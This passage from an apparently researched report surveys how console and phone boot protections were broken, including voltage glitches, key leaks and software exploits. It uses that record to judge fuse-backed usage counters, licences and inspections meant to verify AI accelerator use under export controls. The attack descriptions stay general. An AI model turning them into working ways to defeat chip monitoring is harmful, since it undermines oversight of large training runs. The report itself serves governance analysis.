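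The PlayStation 5 is harder to judge. Someone leaked keys from its boot ROM on December 31, 2025. Maruccia's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys may be out in the wild* describes them as keys that verify the bootloader's signature, while IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* says they let researchers decrypt and study the start-up process. Neither ability lets anyone sign a new bootloader, so the leak makes it easier to look for flaws but is not itself a break.

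### The record by device

In the table, "none" means no public break of the start-up check by the date given.

| Device and launch | First public break | Time from launch | Equipment per device | Labour per device | Hardware affected and later revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, November 2001 | 2002, boot code and key read from the board | Under 14 months | Modchip | Soldering, though some later chips needed none | Microsoft's corrected version also fell |
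| Xbox 360, 2005 | 2007, fuse check bypassed | About 2 years | Microcontroller | Wiring, then automatic guessing that finishes within a day | Models up to 2009; the last revision resisted glitches but not later software exploits |
| PlayStation 3, 2006 | December 2010, signing key calculated | About 4 years | None | Installing software | Some late models held much longer |
| iPhone 4S, 2011 | September 2019, checkm8 | About 8 years | Computer and cable | Repeat at every start | A5 to A11 chips |
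| Xbox One, November 2013 | March 2026, two voltage glitches | 12 years 4 months | Microcontroller | Soldering, removing parts, many restarts | 2013 model only; no public break of the One S or One X |
| PlayStation 4, 2013 | None by March 2026 | Over 12 years | – | – | – |
| Switch, March 2017 | April 2018, boot ROM flaw | 13 months | A piece of wire and a USB connection | Repeat at every full start | Early consoles only |
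| iPhone X, 2017 | September 2019, checkm8 | About 2 years | Computer and cable | Repeat at every start | A5 to A11 chips |
| Revised Switch, September 2019 | By 2021, modchips | About 2 years at most | Modchip | Soldering | – |
| iPhone 11, 2019 | By 2026, usbliter8 | About 7 years at most | USB connection | Repeat at every start | A12 and A13; the A14 appears to block this route |
| Xbox Series X and S, 2020 | None by March 2026 | Over 5 years | – | – | – |
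| PlayStation 5, 2020 | None by October 2026 | Nearly 6 years | – | – | – |
| Switch 2, June 2025 | None by November 2026 | 17 months | – | – | – |

The launch date of the first Xbox comes from Benadjila and Renard's *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque*, a study of console security from the French cybersecurity agency. The revised Switch's launch date comes from LineageOS's *Nintendo Switch v2 [Tablet]*.

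Few sources give equipment prices. The prices researchers published were low, at about $42 for the glitch attack on AMD's server processors and under $100 for restoring an iPhone 5c's memory.

The entry for late PlayStation 3 models may soon change. In September 2026, PlayGround.ru's *Хакеры нашли ключ загрузчика PS3* reported that researchers had extracted a boot key that had been out of reach for almost 20 years. According to the report, the key could lead to full custom firmware on these models.

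### Counting the devices that nobody has broken

Ignoring revised models, five of the nine console families in the table have had a public break, after a median of about two years. That median is too pessimistic because it leaves out the four that remain unbroken. Counting those four as if they had broken today would also be wrong, since it would record the Switch 2 as a failure at 17 months. Treating them as permanently secure would be too optimistic.

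The standard solution is to count each unbroken console only for as long as people have been able to attack it. The Switch 2 is evidence about the first 17 months but not about the third year. At each break, one calculates the share of consoles still under observation that survived, then multiplies these shares together.

| Time after launch | Unbroken consoles still under observation | Breaks | Estimated share still unbroken afterwards |
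|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 9 | 2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| About 2 years | 6 | 1 | 78% × 5/6 = 65% |
| About 4 years | 5 | 1 | 65% × 4/5 = 52% |
| 12 years 4 months | 2 | 1 | 52% × 1/2 = 26% |

About half of the consoles therefore survived beyond four years, but nine consoles are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 52% runs from about 17% to 86%. The 26% figure depends on two consoles, the Xbox One and PlayStation 4.

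The calculation leaves out phones because their breaks are not independent. The checkm8 exploit defeated seven generations of Apple chips on the same day, eight years after the oldest was released and two years after the newest. Treating each generation as a separate break would count the same discovery seven times.

It also assumes that an unbroken console faces the same risk as the others. That is doubtful for the PlayStation 4 and 5, whose owners could get most of what they wanted by exploiting flaws in the operating system. They had less reason to attack the start-up check, so the check's survival is weaker evidence than it looks.

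### Years on sale and weeks of work

The time from launch to a break includes the time when nobody was trying. An organisation that wants to defeat a lock cares more about how much work the break takes.

Hajhamid took about two weeks to jailbreak the Switch 2, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026). He used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and connected two consoles to equipment that let software operate them and read their screens. When a console froze, a smart light switch pressed its power button. Codex first tried the console's browser without success, then found a usable flaw in a $25 programming app from Nintendo's shop.

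The first Switch suffered a much deeper break after 13 months without AI's help, so the dates don't support the claim in Gameblog's *Nintendo ne va pas aimer ça !* that AI explains a jailbreak so soon after launch. The two weeks of work are better evidence that attacks are starting to take less effort. The PlayStation 5's newest firmware also lasted less than three weeks in October 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*. Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, is more cautious and describes an "apparent" kernel exploit shown in a video.

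These were all software attacks, and none defeated a start-up check. But finding the right settings for a glitch also involves restarting a device thousands of times and observing the results, which Hajhamid's equipment did automatically. Survival times from before 2026 may therefore overestimate how long future protection will last.

Breaking the Xbox One took more preparation. Jacobs reports in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* that Markus Gaasedelen built his own instruments to measure the chip's behaviour and time the glitches.

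### One break for every device, or work on each one

The total cost of an attack is the cost of developing it plus the cost per device multiplied by the number of devices. The second part varies far more among the attacks in the table than you would expect from the prices of their equipment.

In the extreme case, the PlayStation 3, Sony had used the same supposedly random number in every signature, which let researchers calculate its private signing key. Once George Hotz published the key, anyone could sign software for every console that trusted it. Software exploits such as Bad Update on the Xbox 360 need no tools but have to run on each device. Attacking the early Switch takes a cable and a piece of wire, while a glitch attack requires opening the device and modifying its board.

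Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators, and modifying each one takes a technician three hours. The job would take 30,000 hours, which is about 15 years of work for one person or nine months for twenty. At $50 an hour, the labour would cost $1.5 million, or 0.5% of the price of the chips if each cost $30,000. That would not deter this owner, although three hours of soldering would deter most console owners. Secrecy would be a bigger problem, because twenty people would know about the work and 10,000 boards would show signs of it.

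The waiting time per device also matters, and sources disagree about it for the Xbox One. DonanımHaber's *“Kırılamaz” denilen Xbox One 13 yıl sonra kırıldı* and iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* both give a success rate of about one in a million starts, while the more detailed account in Semiconductor Engineering gives one in 10,000 with good settings. The lower rate would mean waiting weeks per console instead of hours, but it probably describes the search for those settings. DonanımHaber reports that researchers expect someone to develop a modchip for the attack.

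Attacks that spread easily through software are often easier for the vendor to stop. Relapse, a jailbreak for the PlayStation 5, works on firmware 7.00 to 13.60 without hardware changes. Sony blocked it in version 14.00, released on September 16, 2026, 13 days before the jailbreak became public, according to Bauer's *Neuer PS5-Jailbreak trifft selbst aktuelle Konsolen*. Owners can keep the jailbreak by refusing the update, but Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* relays reports that one new game already required 14.00 for its latest download. An accelerator vendor could put similar pressure on owners only if those owners needed something from its newer firmware.

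If the vendor stops issuing updates, attacks tend to get easier. Bad Update, an Xbox 360 exploit, originally succeeded about a third of the time and could take 20 minutes. In September 2026, *Bad Avatar 1.3 verbessert den XBOX 360 Hack* (2026) reported higher success rates and faster starts for a related exploit. A month later the developer Grimdoomer released Peer Pressure, which exploits delays in the console's hard drive. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes it as persistent, whereas owners had to repeat Bad Update after every restart. Owners of the last hardware revision, which is still reputed to resist physical attacks, no longer need a physical attack.

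### Why attacking a chip's interior costs more

Every break in the table relied on software or on signals that an owner can reach from outside the chip. Harrison and colleagues give two reasons why opening the chip and tampering with the die, the silicon inside, costs far more.

The parts on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a die, so an attacker can work on a board with a soldering iron, a microscope and a debugging tool. Working on a die requires probing stations or machines that cut and rebuild wires with an ion beam, which cost more to buy and run.

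A die is also harder to understand than a circuit board. A board has tens to thousands of components, and the signals between them often have a recognisable purpose. A chip can have more than a billion transistors, and the attacker has to work out which of them to change.

Microsoft therefore left tampering with the die out of the Xbox One's threat model, because it reasoned that such an attack would cost more than several games, but it treated every exposed pin as a possible point of attack. Gaasedelen's 2026 break used voltage glitching, which Harrison and colleagues class as a board attack because the supply voltage is another signal that an attacker can control from outside. The break defeated a defence that Microsoft had meant to provide, so it doesn't show that leaving out die tampering was wrong.

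Microsoft had made a worse estimate for the first Xbox. The console sent the key for the next bootloader unencrypted between chips, partly so that Microsoft could avoid paying for a custom processor. Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to read, but Andrew Huang read it with custom hardware. The replacement key was exposed in the same way.

The comparison with several games depends on what the attacker stands to gain. An owner who wants to hide a training run worth millions of dollars could afford laboratory work that no player would pay for, at least on a few chips.

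### Who publishes, and why

Most of the recorded breaks were made by people who wanted others to know. A state or criminal group that defeated a console's lock would have good reason to keep quiet, so the first break may have come earlier than the first public one. When the hacking group fail0verflow published its version of the Switch exploit in 2018, it said that several people had already found the flaw independently. *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* also explains that the group had hesitated to release exploits for fear of helping piracy, but expected a modchip seller might publish first. The Switch's 13 months therefore include some time when people knew of the flaw and kept it private.

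Benadjila and Renard warn that the public documentation is scattered, incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and that attackers often explain their exploits cryptically. Attackers also rarely publish failed attempts. If ten capable teams had each spent a year on the Xbox Series X without success, that would be strong evidence that its protection is hard to break, but outsiders could not distinguish this from no one having tried.

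People's motives also affect which lock they attack. Pirates need a method that customers can install, hobbyists want to run their own programs, and a repairer may only want to return a phone to firmware that works. They don't usually need to fool an inspector afterwards. The owner of an accelerator would need to do so, but might have to succeed only once.

Popular devices attract more attackers, and so do devices with exclusive games. In crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, several commenters say the Xbox One went unhacked for so long because it lacked exclusive games. Most of its library also ran on ordinary computers, so pirates and cheats had easier targets. Another commenter points out that the console still sold in large numbers and that breaking any Microsoft product brings prestige.

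The thread also contains a second-hand account of Gaasedelen's talk, according to which the first consoles shipped with some anti-glitch protection switched off because Microsoft had not finished debugging it. iGuides instead attributes the safety of later models to a double check at start-up. If the account in the thread is right, the version that lasted 12 years had the weakest glitch defences. It would then have survived more because of its other defences, or because attackers lacked interest, than because of any glitch protection that a chip designer could copy.

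### Did a legal way to run code protect the Xbox One?

Microsoft lets Xbox One owners register for a developer mode and run their own programs. A commenter in crtasm's thread recalls a Microsoft developer saying the company did this deliberately to separate hobbyists from pirates, so the two groups would have no reason to work together.

The idea is plausible because Benadjila and Renard found that by the time of the Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3, the main attackers were skilled hobbyists who wanted to run Linux and their own software. Giving them a legal way to do so could remove much of the expertise pirates had relied on. But the mode was only a partial substitute. Another commenter complains that it limits memory, requires government identification and is unavailable on banned consoles.

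The PlayStation 4 is the best comparison for the Xbox One because it came out in the same year but gave owners no developer mode. Its start-up check also has no widely documented public break, so a lock can last that long without such a mode. However, the PlayStation 4's operating system had several public exploits that let owners run unapproved software, while the Xbox One's had fewer. The developer mode may have drawn hobbyists away from attacking the Xbox One, but stronger separation between programs and a shortage of exclusive games would also explain the difference.

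The developer mode probably reduced the number of people attacking the Xbox One, but the record doesn't show by how much. An accelerator vendor could not count on a similar effect, because the chip's owner can already run its own programs and would attack the chip to hide them.

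## Judging a fuse-backed log counter in an AI accelerator

NVIDIA already protects firmware on its data-centre chips against rollback. The product brief for its H100 NVL, an accelerator for large AI models, lists rollback protection among the functions of the CEC, a device that checks the graphics processor's firmware before letting the processor start. In the 2024 proposal *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, James Petrie quotes the brief and infers that this protection needs memory that an owner can't easily rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare space in such memory to record which compute licences a chip has used.

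Each licence names one chip, carries a number and allows a set amount of work, for example 10^15 clock cycles. The chip checks the regulator's signature and accepts the licence only if its number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the number. Petrie proposed keeping this record in unused fuses so that an owner could not restore an older one. The scheme already relies on the version floor to keep out older firmware that has no licence check. Using the same kind of counter for the licence record would avoid the need for a new kind of storage.

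Petrie estimated that a chip might have "maybe 10s or 100s of unused bits" but could not determine the number for the H100. The brief's description of the CEC does not mention fuses, so the device may keep its minimum version in other protected memory.

### What has followed since 2024

No chip maker appears to have announced a licence counter of this kind, and later proposals relied less on fuses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers fuses practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. For totals that rise quickly, it suggests saving the count to flash memory about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. This gives a much finer count than fuses would, but the owner may be able to rewrite the flash memory.

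*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) largely gives up stored counts. In its main design, the chip generates a nonce and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, so it need not store old licences. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the operator needs a new licence after every restart. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection.

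One variant in the same paper still uses one-time bits. It builds each nonce from an identifier and a count of past licences, and would need about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. That is at least several times the number Petrie expected to find unused on existing chips, but a new chip could include them.

Measuring the work is less advanced than storing the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. It repeats an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that about four more years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. On that estimate, a project that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and late 2034.

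### How much work fits between two burns

The Nintendo Switch used about two dozen fuse steps in nine years to enforce its minimum firmware version. A log counter needs far more steps, because an owner can erase whatever the chip has logged since the last fuse was burned.

With 100 fuses and a service life of five years, the chip can burn one fuse every 18 days. Petrie's example licence would use them faster. At 1.7 GHz, a realistic clock speed for a data-centre accelerator, it lasts:

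10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

A hundred such licences would last 681 days, which is under two years. To cover five years, each would have to allow about 2.7 × 10^15 cycles.

The table gives the time between burns over five years. The last column assumes the designer stores every bit three times, as the Caliptra specification recommends for version counters.

| Fuses available | One fuse per step | Three fuses per step |
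|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 609 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 55 days |
| 500 | 3.7 days | 11 days |
| 2,000 | 22 hours | 2.7 days |

An hourly step would take almost 44,000 fuses, or three times that with redundancy.

If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they complete about 6 × 10^24 operations in the 18 days between burns. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. One interval between burns could therefore hide more than half of a training run of that size, and with about 16,000 chips it could hide all of it.

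The rule that triggers the burn can make this worse. If the chip burns a fuse after every 18 days of *logged* work, an owner can run it for 17 days and then restore the old log. This also resets the count towards the next burn, so the owner can repeat it for years without ever burning a fuse. Burning fuses on a calendar schedule avoids this, but it requires a clock that keeps running when the power is off and that the owner can't slow down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists such clocks as a subject for research.

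Petrie's 2024 design avoids the problem by recording the licence before the work begins and keeping the remaining allowance only in working memory, so there is no older copy to restore. However, every restart wastes whatever is left of the licence. With 18-day licences, a chip that restarts once a month needs two licences a month, and 100 fuses last a little over four years. If the chip restarts every week, the fuses last less than two years.

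If the other protections held, a licence count of this kind puts an upper limit on how much work the chip has done. A chip that has used 40 licences cannot have done more work than 40 licences allow. That may be enough for an agreement that limits total computing. An inspector who wants to know whether the work was one large training run or thousands of small jobs still needs the log.

### What to expect of the count and the code

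Once a fuse has burnt, the count will very probably not go back, since no public attack on a console or phone has reversed a burnt fuse. Making sure the fuse burns is harder. The Xbox 360's counter depended on a resistor that owners could remove. Petrie acknowledges that the 2025 design has a similar dependence, because its one-time bits need a high voltage from outside the circuit that holds them.

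The safest design would copy the Switch, which reads the fuses back and halts if the burn failed. A counter in a separate device, which the CEC seems to be, would also need an authenticated link to the processor, unlike a counter on the processor's own die.

The code around the counter is more likely to fail than the fuses. In Petrie's 2024 design, the licence check and the regulator's public key are both in the firmware. If an owner finds a flaw that lets them run their own program, they can skip the check, whatever the fuses contain. Petrie recommends thorough testing, reviewers from outside the chip company and rewards for people who report flaws. These would help, but the Xbox 360's hypervisor was built carefully and still had a flaw.

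If large, frequently updated firmware can access the key that authenticates the log, a capable owner will probably obtain that key during the chip's service life, even though about half of the console families went more than four years without a public break.

A small, separate security processor has better prospects, judging by the record of Apple's Secure Enclave. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* favours such components because a small circuit has fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed, and engineers have a realistic chance of proving mathematically that it rules out some kinds of attack.

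The small processor also needs a trustworthy measurement to record. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power use. They are meant to help programmers find faults and improve performance, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that users can reset such counters. A log based on them would need new circuits that the owner's software cannot control. Several independent measurements would also help, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie suggests that a chip should cancel the rest of its current licence if its readings disagree.

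### What to expect of the check and the outside observer

A single check at start-up will probably not hold against an owner with time, equipment and unlimited access to the chip. The glitch attack on AMD's server processors took less than an hour on average, and researchers have since published other physical attacks on secure hardware in data-centre machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that confidential computing, which hides a cloud customer's data from the company running the machine, is generally not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. It also quotes a RAND report, according to which NVIDIA's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

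Accelerator designers have some options that console makers lacked. A chip that runs for a month at a time can wait several minutes at each start, and a licence system repeats its check, without a restart, whenever the chip loads a new licence. Checks spread through normal operation are harder to defeat than one check at a predictable moment. However, the 2024 proposal notes that an owner might find ways to use the chip that avoid these checks, and recommends attaching them to operations the chip must perform often.

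Tamper sensors are harder to use in a large cluster than in a console. If each chip raised a false alarm once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm erased an allowance or stopped a training run, operators would press the vendor to make the sensors less sensitive, which would also help an owner who wanted to cheat.

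The outside observer can make up for some failures on the chip. With weekly reports, an owner who restores an old log can hide at most a week's work, even if the next fuse is not due for another two weeks. The fuses then matter mainly when reports stop arriving. But the owner must be under some obligation to report, because an accelerator loses little by staying offline, unlike a console banned from online play.

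Because a stolen key produces valid signatures, the observer also needs evidence that does not come from the chip. Electricity use is the most practical source, because data centres already meter it. At 700 watts each, 10,000 accelerators use about 3 million kilowatt-hours in 18 days, and an operator would have trouble explaining that consumption if its logs showed the chips were idle. But electricity use doesn't distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Power monitoring is better suited to exposing a large contradiction than to checking a single chip's log.

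### Whether phones are a fair comparison

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the American security think tank CNAS, argues that much of the necessary technology is already in wide use. Its examples include iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps and Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres. But it says that commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and that chip companies would have to strengthen them.

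Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, objects to the comparison with phones. The Secure Enclave has largely held up, but someone trying to escape an export control has far more at stake than someone trying to modify an iPhone, and will spend more to do it. He concludes that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to keep its value, and that designers should assume an adversary will find and use any flaw in it.

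Rohlf is right that survival times from phones and consoles probably overstate how long a log counter would last, but they are still evidence of which designs fail. If hobbyists found a flaw in a boot ROM with little equipment or time, a laboratory could have found it too. The Secure Enclave's better record supports CNAS's preference for a separate security module, though it doesn't show that such a module would survive an attack by a state.

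CNAS also distinguishes between owners who would spend little and greatly fear discovery, owners who would spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and owners who would attack the chips openly. Most console owners had small budgets like the first group but, like the third, didn't care about being seen. A company secretly breaking an agreement would belong in the second group, and consoles provide few direct examples of that group.

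### What the owner's money can buy

Petrie designed the 2025 off-switch to resist a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Ruining 100 accelerators while developing an attack would cost it $3 million, or 0.3% of the budget, whereas console hackers often worked with a handful of units.

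A sensible owner would still not spend the whole sum. Rohlf points out that an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs, and that the mechanism gives no protection if comparable chips without it are available. If a smuggler sells an unmonitored accelerator for $50,000, the owner has little reason to spend more than that on defeating the counter in a monitored one. The counter has to cost more to defeat than the owner's other ways of getting the same work done unseen, and those alternatives will be plentiful early on, while most chips in use have no counter.

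The high price of accelerators also helps the defence. A maker of $30,000 accelerators can afford a better security processor, a hardened enclosure and months of testing without raising the price much, which Microsoft could not do with the first Xbox.

An owner trying to defeat the counter would usually need to alter many accelerators. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* prioritizes stopping cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips, and predicts that delicate hardware work would be unreliable at that scale. Rohlf similarly wants the cost of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips.

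Glitch attacks that require soldering meet this condition, but Rohlf also wants attacks to be extremely costly, and a few hours of a technician's time cost little compared with a chip. Factories can also organise such work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. These reports suggest that an attacker could find the labour to alter thousands of boards, although those lines were not defeating a security feature. Laboratory work inside each chip would be much harder to repeat. Software flaws fail the condition altogether, because the same program works on every chip.

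A state could insert a hidden weakness into a chip during design or manufacture, a route that console makers rarely had to consider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this a greater concern than altering thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory, which it judges economically implausible even for a state. The weakness would be present in the whole production run, and no fuse or start-up check protects against it. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

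Short product cycles could limit the damage from a break. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes that an accelerator lasts about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two years, after which attackers would have to start again if the vendor had fixed the flaw. Relying on this is risky, because the checkm8 exploit worked on seven generations of Apple chips. A vendor that reuses its boot ROM across generations loses much of the benefit.

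### The need to stay unnoticed

Unlike most console hackers, an organisation hiding a training run has to keep its engineers, purchases, altered boards and electricity use from attracting attention. This need for secrecy may protect a log counter more than any single circuit would.

Informants are an obvious risk. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), one of its sponsors. The bill would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* gives the reward as 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, so a $100 million fine could bring an informant $10 million to $30 million. If altering the boards took twenty technicians, each would have a strong reason to report it. But the bill concerns breaches of export controls, so it would cover a falsified usage log only if keeping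 an accurate log were a condition of the export.

The need to hide tampering protects the counters only while their owner cares about being caught. A government that had decided to leave an agreement could break them openly and accept the consequences. The log would still have served its purpose if it gave the other parties an early warning.

### Many small locks or a visible seal

A determined owner will probably get past any single lock eventually, and two recent proposals respond to this differently. Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small but essential part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that directs data. Defeating one block would achieve almost nothing, so an owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

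Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks verify licences with a public key, so the chip contains no secret for an owner to extract. That removes the weakness that ruined the Xbox 360's lockdown counter.

Having many blocks helps only if they fail independently. If all 10,000 are copies of one circuit with the same design mistake, one discovery may defeat them all, so Petrie recommends mixing several different designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expresses doubt that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against glitches and attackers who infer secrets from power use. It also notes that the blocks are spread over the chip, so no single hardened enclosure surrounds them. No console or phone used a comparable arrangement, and the idea has not been tested in practice.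 It would also help licences more than logs, because Petrie leaves the design of a record of the chip's work, spread across the blocks, to future research.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for a less demanding goal. Cheating should cost companies and private groups more than complying, and cheating by states should leave evidence that an inspector can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on seals, records and visits rather than trying to make nuclear material impossible to move. CNAS had earlier recommended tamper evidence as a practical next step where occasional inspections are possible.

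This approach is stronger for large fleets. Suppose an owner has altered some of 10,000 accelerators, and an inspector who can recognise an altered one picks chips at random.

| Altered chips | Chips inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 300 | 95% |

A fairly small inspection is therefore likely to catch an owner who alters enough chips to hide a large training run. The inspector should give little notice, but still needs a register of chips to detect swaps.

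Such an inspection would have caught console glitch attacks that involved soldering, but not software attacks such as Bad Update and checkm8. A tamper-evident enclosure would therefore protect a log counter against the more laborious attacks but leave the code as its weak point. Inspectors could partly compensate by reading the firmware directly from the chip's memory, but an owner who had already copied the log's key could restore the approved firmware before they arrived.

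### Kill switches and the bills in Congress

NVIDIA opposes giving anyone a hidden way to control its products. *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page supporting new legislation, quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The objection has substance because a licence system gives its operator the power to stop chips, and a thief or a hostile government might acquire that power. Petrie warns in a 2025 paper that if someone destroyed every copy of the key that signs licences, the chips would stop working permanently.

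Opponents of built-in controls often cite the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave its agencies a way to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that an AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in the chip in 1994, and that only one commercial phone ever used it. Buyers outside the United States have another reason to distrust such controls, because they would depend on an American company or agency to keep their data centres running.

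A log counter can record the work, report a mismatch and let the chip keep running, which would meet much of NVIDIA's objection to kill switches. But if an accelerator keeps running after a failed fuse burn, only someone who reads the report can impose a penalty. The design therefore needs a reliable observer with the power to act, and a vendor that rules out automatic shutdown should be able to name that observer.

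The main bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, covers where chips are but does not cover how much work they have done. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that it would make chip companies track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had obtained one. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version the committee approved did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted some of their existing security practices.

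The wording has changed over time, which may explain the different descriptions. A text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would give the government one year to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of illegal diversion. An earlier draft on the committee's site defined such mechanisms broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. A fuse-based counter could fall within that definition, but it would not by itself show where a chip was. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause under which nothing in the Act requires a kill switch, so the Act would not oblige anyone to adopt Petrie's licences.

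By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It was still pending on December 3. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group, estimates up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the proposed chip measures will pass.

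NVIDIA has meanwhile accepted more outside checking. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require non-US neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool helps verify the identity and location of chips and covers more than 100,000, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery, but has not said what happens to a customer who fails one. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

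World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's own servers, with no location device or remote switch in the chip. The record of consoles gives little reason to trust software on a machine the adversary controls, so the inspections are probably more valuable than the program. A log counter would need the same inspections and list of chips.

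A vendor would therefore add a usage counter only by choice or as a condition of export. CNAS suggested that the government could encourage voluntary adoption by promising chip companies access to certain foreign markets if their products had the required security features.
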